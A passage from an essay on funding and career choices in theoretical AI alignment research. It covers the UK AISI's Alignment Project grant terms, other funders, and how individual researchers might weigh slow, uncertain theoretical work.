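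### Who pays for alignment theory, and on what terms

The largest recent fund open to such work is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with about £15 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced in February 2026 that new backers had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The other backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and Schmidt Sciences. Pooling money partly solves the problem that each funder would rather let the others pay for the experiment, although each backer may still score applications by its own criteria.

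AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications in the first round, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or fewer than one in thirteen, at an average of about £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to them. Theory was eligible, as AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists topics roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and the winning projects include work in mathematics, learning theory and economics. One winner, Dirk Bergemann, is an economist whose models of how to finance innovation also use exponential bandits. He and his colleagues will study how rules and incentives could help control AI systems.

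AISI is much less patient than HHMI. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* requires applicants to work at a university, nonprofit or company. AISI judges whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver. An actionable project has clear, tangible outputs and a plan for using or sharing them. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers report on agreed milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. At the end, it checks whether the researchers achieved everything they had agreed to.

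A public body has good reasons to account for its spending this way, and milestones need not discourage risk if they reward honest attempts. But a theorist who promises to prove a theorem by March is likely to choose one she already expects to prove. These terms suit well-defined theoretical projects of a year or two better than an open search for the right definitions. Payment in arrears is also hard on a small nonprofit, which has to pay salaries before the money arrives.

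Researchers doing slow work also can't count on the fund continuing. In February the government said that a second round would open, and AISI expected it in the summer. By August 2026, AISI's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and called a similar programme in 2026 unlikely, though AISI expected to run other academic grants. AISI's *Grants* also describes a Challenge Fund, which offers smaller awards of £50,000 to £200,000, paid in arrears on much the same terms and aimed mostly at security problems. A ten-year theoretical project that relied on any of these programmes would need to find new funding several times.

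Two other funders matter to theorists. ARIA, a British government agency for high-risk research, contributes to the Alignment Project. In 2024 it also launched its own £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. In 2025 Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving that November) opened a call for about $40 million of technical safety research. Most of the call's 21 topics involved experiments on AI models, but a few were theoretical.

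### The researcher's own decision

A funder can put a fifth of her budget into a long shot and the rest into safer work, but a researcher can't easily divide a career that way. Even if the field should keep some people working on agent foundations, it doesn't follow that any particular researcher should be one of them.

With the earlier figures, eight researchers have about a 1.7% chance of producing the first unplanned use in the next five years. Without her, the chance falls to about 1.5%, so her five years of work add about a 1 in 500 chance of success. Someone who believes a sound theory could prevent a catastrophe may find that well worth five years. She should still compare it with what she could do in other safety research, where results tend to come sooner.

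The career risk of slow work falls mostly on the researcher, as it did on Abram Demski when MIRI closed its team. Ederer and Manso found that cautious players who earned a share of all profits were less likely than bolder ones to find the best strategy, and cautious researchers on short grants may likewise choose safe topics. People with tenure, savings or unusual confidence find it easier to stay. This can give outsiders a skewed view of a slow programme, because the people still working on it tend to be those who were most optimistic about it.

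Personal fit is easier to test than the programme's prospects. A newcomer can spend six months on one open problem and show the result to a logician or computer scientist who doesn't care about AI safety. If that person finds it interesting, the newcomer has evidence of her ability and a possible route into a neighbouring field. She can work on the programme for a while without believing it will succeed, provided she has a reason to think she is good at it.

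Each departure also does more damage as the field shrinks, because fewer people remain who know which approaches failed and why. Written records that others can read reduce this loss, but much of MIRI's later work was never public. Programmers could learn quaternions from old books after decades of neglect, whereas Nash's remarks on large populations were in an unpublished thesis and didn't help biologists. A specialist who decides to leave can therefore preserve a good part of her work's value by spending her last few months writing it up, including the failures, and a funder who has lost faith in the programme could still sensibly pay her to do it.
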